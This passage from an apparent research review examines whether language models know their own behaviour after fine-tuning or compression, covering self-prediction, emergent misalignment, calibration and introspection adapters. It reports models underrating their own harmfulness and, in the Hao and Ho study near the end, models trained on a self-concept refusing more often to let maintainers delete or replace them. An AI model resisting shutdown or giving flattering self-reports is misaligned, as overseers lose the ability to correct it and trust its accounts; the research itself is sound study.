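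Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its response internally and then works out the property it was asked about. If so, the prediction comes from the same weights as the behaviour, so there is no separate belief to go out of date. This would also explain why the models failed on long responses. For example, they did no better than guessing when asked about the main character of a story they would write.

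As a control, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the first one's responses. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, so a difference in capability can't fully explain the advantage. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that such an advantage could still come from differences in the models' training data or built-in tendencies. The advantage disappeared for behaviour like that in the invented example. When the models predicted whether Llama would switch its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

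Other researchers have asked models about their general habits instead of single responses. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code or make risky decisions, and the models could later describe these habits even though the training data only demonstrated them. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) built on that work in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which also made the models harmful on unrelated topics, a side effect called emergent misalignment. They then tried to reverse it by training the models on correct answers or secure code.

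Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness. In the trivia models, the repair stage lowered self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered measured harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43. The largest model almost recovered, while the two smaller ones stayed much more harmful than they rated themselves. The measured score uses the worst of ten responses to each prompt, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the repair had worked.

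### Self-reports that did not

A model's self-reports can also depend on how someone asks. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned AI system and a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Prompts with a harmful response in ten tries |
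|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The last three models always chose the aligned description, although two of them were among the most harmful of the six. Training had still changed how they rated themselves. When Weckauff and colleagues asked the three models for self-ratings, their misalignment scores were 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

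A model may also follow a rule without being able to state it. In Agarwal's recipe experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the model listed an average of 0.48 of the five banned ingredients as ones it avoids before training, and 0.16 after. With reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for leaving the ingredients out, the average fell to 0.07. Adding 20 examples in which the model named all five made no difference.

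The model seems to have learned to suppress certain words rather than to follow a rule about its own recipes. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would put in the traditional version of each dish, the original model named at least one banned ingredient for 93% of dishes, but the trained versions did so for only 36% and 14%. If a model has stopped writing the word "butter", it can hardly list butter among the ingredients it avoids.

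Agarwal reports that direct questions worked better. When asked which ingredients it would use, the model correctly predicted whether each one would appear in its recipe 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often the model avoids each ingredient. But garlic appeared in 81% of the recipes behind the 87.8% figure, which is impossible for a model that leaves out all five ingredients about 90% of the time. The figure may therefore describe the untrained model.

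Blandfort and Pawar provide broader evidence, from nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure. They tested nine models and ran three of them both with and without reasoning, making 12 entries. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and a model's measured behaviour.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
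| Description of the situation, asked about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI in general | +0.16 |
| Exact test items, asked about itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items, asked about AI in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items, other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance, but either way, asking about the model itself gave no advantage. On some of the evaluations, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model and the self-reports still missed it, so the lack of advantage isn't because all models behave alike.

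Asking models about themselves had one consistent effect: on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they estimated their own rates at about 15 percentage points below those of AI in general. In the invented example, part of the 35-point shortfall could therefore come from a bias toward favorable self-estimates rather than an outdated self-model, which is another reason to ask the original model as well.

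### The fixed-point problem

An obvious remedy is to train a model on a record of its own behaviour, but that training also changes the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. A fixed point would be a model whose behaviour still matches the record after training.

Suppose that training a model on a record that lists its rate of some behaviour as 20% raises the true rate to 30%. The developers could start again from the original model and train it on a record of 30%, which might produce a rate of 31%. A record of 31% might then produce 31.1%. Here the record and the behaviour soon agree, but if each round moved the behaviour further than the last, the two would never agree.

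Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of training on each of four models. They measured how much more readily a model endorses a statement when endorsing it means answering "yes" instead of "no", and trained the model to predict its own rates of agreement. They then scored its predictions on 40 new categories of question against its behaviour both before and after training.

| Model | Correlation with new behaviour | Correlation with old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
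|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.934 | 0.736 | 0.269 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.949 | 0.942 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.851 | 0.949 | 0.117 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.719 | 0.713 | 0.042 |

In Blandfort and Pawar's results, Qwen is a clearer example than Llama of a model that partly describes its former behaviour. Qwen's predictions fit the record it learned from better than they fit its current behaviour, so a developer who scored it only against that record would overestimate its self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar single out Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour much better than its old behaviour.

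After fine-tuning, all four models predicted their own behaviour better than the originals had predicted theirs. However, Blandfort and Pawar found no consistent improvement across models on sycophancy or general knowledge, and some of the gains elsewhere had nothing to do with self-knowledge. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because fine-tuning had made Gemma more typical. Only the remaining 0.29 can count as specific to Gemma.

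### Single answers and rates

Binder and colleagues' result and Blandfort and Pawar's can both be right, because predicting one short response is a different ability from predicting how often something will happen across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by giving four models the same kind of training that Binder and colleagues used. Llama's accuracy at predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reported rates and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed the same pattern.

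The paper suggests an explanation but doesn't test it. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the response it will give, and training can teach it to report that information. Such a report stays current because it draws on the model's present activity. But no single calculation contains how often the model responds a certain way across hundreds of situations, so the model can only memorise that rate, which can go out of date.

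The studies also use different controls. Binder and colleagues compared each model with a second model trained on the first one's responses. Blandfort and Pawar consider comparison with other models' measured behaviour a stronger test, because a second model can learn only from the examples it gets. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of the same model but didn't include a question about AI in general, so their results can't rule out that a model trained on harmful data might rate any AI system worse.

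There is also evidence that models can detect a temporary disturbance. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a pattern representing a concept, such as bread, to a model's internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Some models detected the injection at moderate rates with no false alarms. In one model family with public checkpoints, this ability appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but not after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. However, these experiments tested whether models could detect a disturbance as it happened, and a lasting change to the weights may leave nothing unusual to detect.

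Developers can also train a model's self-reporting separately. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes small add-on networks that make a fine-tuned model state what it has learned, and calls untrained self-reports unreliable. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, present an alternative adapter that requires only the model and its fine-tuning data. It detected all seven implanted behaviours. They report that the earlier adapter missed some of these and consistently described wrong behaviours instead, and that theirs roughly halved the rate of such errors. Developers can remove an adapter after collecting the reports, so the training need not change the deployed model. Because a confident description of the wrong behaviour is worse than none, they still have to check the reports against measured behaviour.

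### Confidence after fine-tuning and compression

A model's confidence in its answers is also a belief about itself, and a developer can test it without asking the model about its habits. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that pretrained models are generally well calibrated when they predict the next word, and that later training makes their calibration significantly worse.

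*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence measures on six models and three tasks, for 216 combinations. It scored each measure by how well it ranked a model's outputs from best to worst. After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 combinations (43 statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 statistically significant). The study concludes that nobody can predict from the original model whether fine-tuning will make the ranking better or worse.

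That near-even split may be partly an artefact. One of the measures is the average probability of each word, and another is entropy, which is high when the model is unsure. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the scores for these two measures changed by similar amounts in opposite directions, as they would if the analysis had treated high entropy as high confidence. Word probability by itself became a better guide in 13 of the 18 cases and a worse one in five, four of them on maths problems. The size of the changes is less likely to be an artefact. Some scores moved by more than 0.6 on a scale where 0 is random ranking and 1 is perfect.

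Fine-tuning can also distort a model's confidence on material outside the tuning data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that models became overconfident in languages with little available text, even though the tuning data didn't include those languages and the models' performance in them hadn't improved.

Compression is a less obvious kind of change because it is meant to let a model run on fewer resources without altering what it does. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, and pruning removes some of them. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models often stayed accurate but became less well calibrated, so an accuracy test alone would have missed the change.

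Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, looked at facts that a model had known before compression and got wrong afterwards. Across three models and 11 compression methods, the compressed models often gave these new wrong answers with moderate to high confidence. In those cases, like the robot with the damaged motor, they acted as if they still had an ability they had lost.

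A better calibration score doesn't always mean a better model. Wu and colleagues found that under severe compression, confidence sometimes stayed high and sometimes collapsed along with accuracy. A model that is right 2% of the time and is always 2% confident has zero calibration error but is useless. Developers therefore need to check accuracy and calibration together, and to look separately at the answers that have become wrong.

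A developer can also act on an outdated diagnosis of a model's confidence. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) had found that, after allowing for difficulty, Llama-3-8B was worst at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in science. He trained it on science questions to fix this, but the training didn't help. The diagnosis came from a 5-bit version of the model, while the test of the training used a 16-bit version. When he ran both versions on the same 3,000 questions, arts and literature ranked last of four subjects at 5 bits and first at 16 bits.

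The reordering that Cacioli attributes to quantisation may just reflect an unstable measure. Science ranked last in his original 5-bit diagnosis and first in the new 5-bit test, where only the questions had changed. A simpler measure, the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, ranked the four subjects in the same order for both versions.

A model's stated confidence should be checked separately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but their stated confidence follows a different, almost unrelated signal. Fine-tuning could therefore damage one signal without affecting the other.

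### Self-descriptions that change choices

A self-description can alter the language model it describes. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five models to identify with one of five things: their weights, the running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues. For example, some dialogues stated that the model is its weights and ends when they no longer exist. They removed anything from the dialogues that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

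They then presented scenarios in which a maintainer proposes to end one of the five things. Compared with the original models, the tuned versions refused to end the thing they identified with more often:

| What the model identifies with | Increase in refusals |
|---|---|
| Its weights | 45 points |
| The running process | 52 points |
| Its model family | 27 points |
| Its goal | 8 points |
| Its preferences | 24 points |

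Refusals to end the other four things fell more often than they rose, so the models hadn't simply become more likely to refuse in general. Their answers also depended on what would replace them. When the current copy would be deleted and its work handed to an identical one, the models that identified with their weights agreed 74% of the time, compared with 47% for the originals. When the replacement was unrelated, they agreed 18% of the time, compared with 58% for the originals. These were choices in written scenarios, and the models might act differently with real control over a system.

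If developers retrain a model to correct its account of itself, they may change its behaviour again. They need to re-measure that behaviour afterwards, even if the new training data contain only descriptions of the model.

### How far the Bayesian terms apply

An engineer can read the mean and standard deviation of a robot's prior for its motor's gain, but a language model stores no such distribution for its own habits. If asked how often it does something, it may answer 25%, but that single number doesn't show whether 60% would be outside the expected range. Asking many times doesn't solve this, because consistent answers can still be wrong. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-predictions were highly repeatable even where they were inaccurate.

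One theory of fine-tuning resembles Bayesian updating. As Weckauff and colleagues explain it, a pretrained model can imitate many characters, and training data are evidence about which one the assistant is. Training on bad medical advice makes a malicious assistant more plausible, which would affect both the model's behaviour and its self-reports. If a single belief about character controlled both, they should change together, but in three of the six Qwen models they didn't. An early analysis of the models' internal activity also suggests that harmful behaviour and self-assessment are encoded separately.

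Most of the self-reports that Blandfort and Pawar collected matched the model poorly even before anyone changed it, so it would be misleading to call them "stale", which implies they were once accurate.

The terms do apply exactly to the developers' beliefs about the model. Suppose the old rate of 20% in the invented example came from 100 conversations. If the developers started from a uniform prior, their distribution for the rate now has a mean of about 21% and a standard deviation of 4 points. After fine-tuning, they run 20 new conversations and the model gives way in 12. If the old distribution still held, the model would give way in 12 or more about five times in 10,000. This is an ordinary prior-data conflict, and the developers can find it without asking the model about itself. They have to draw the new conversations from the same mix of topics and users, or they could mistake a harder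 batch for a change in the model.
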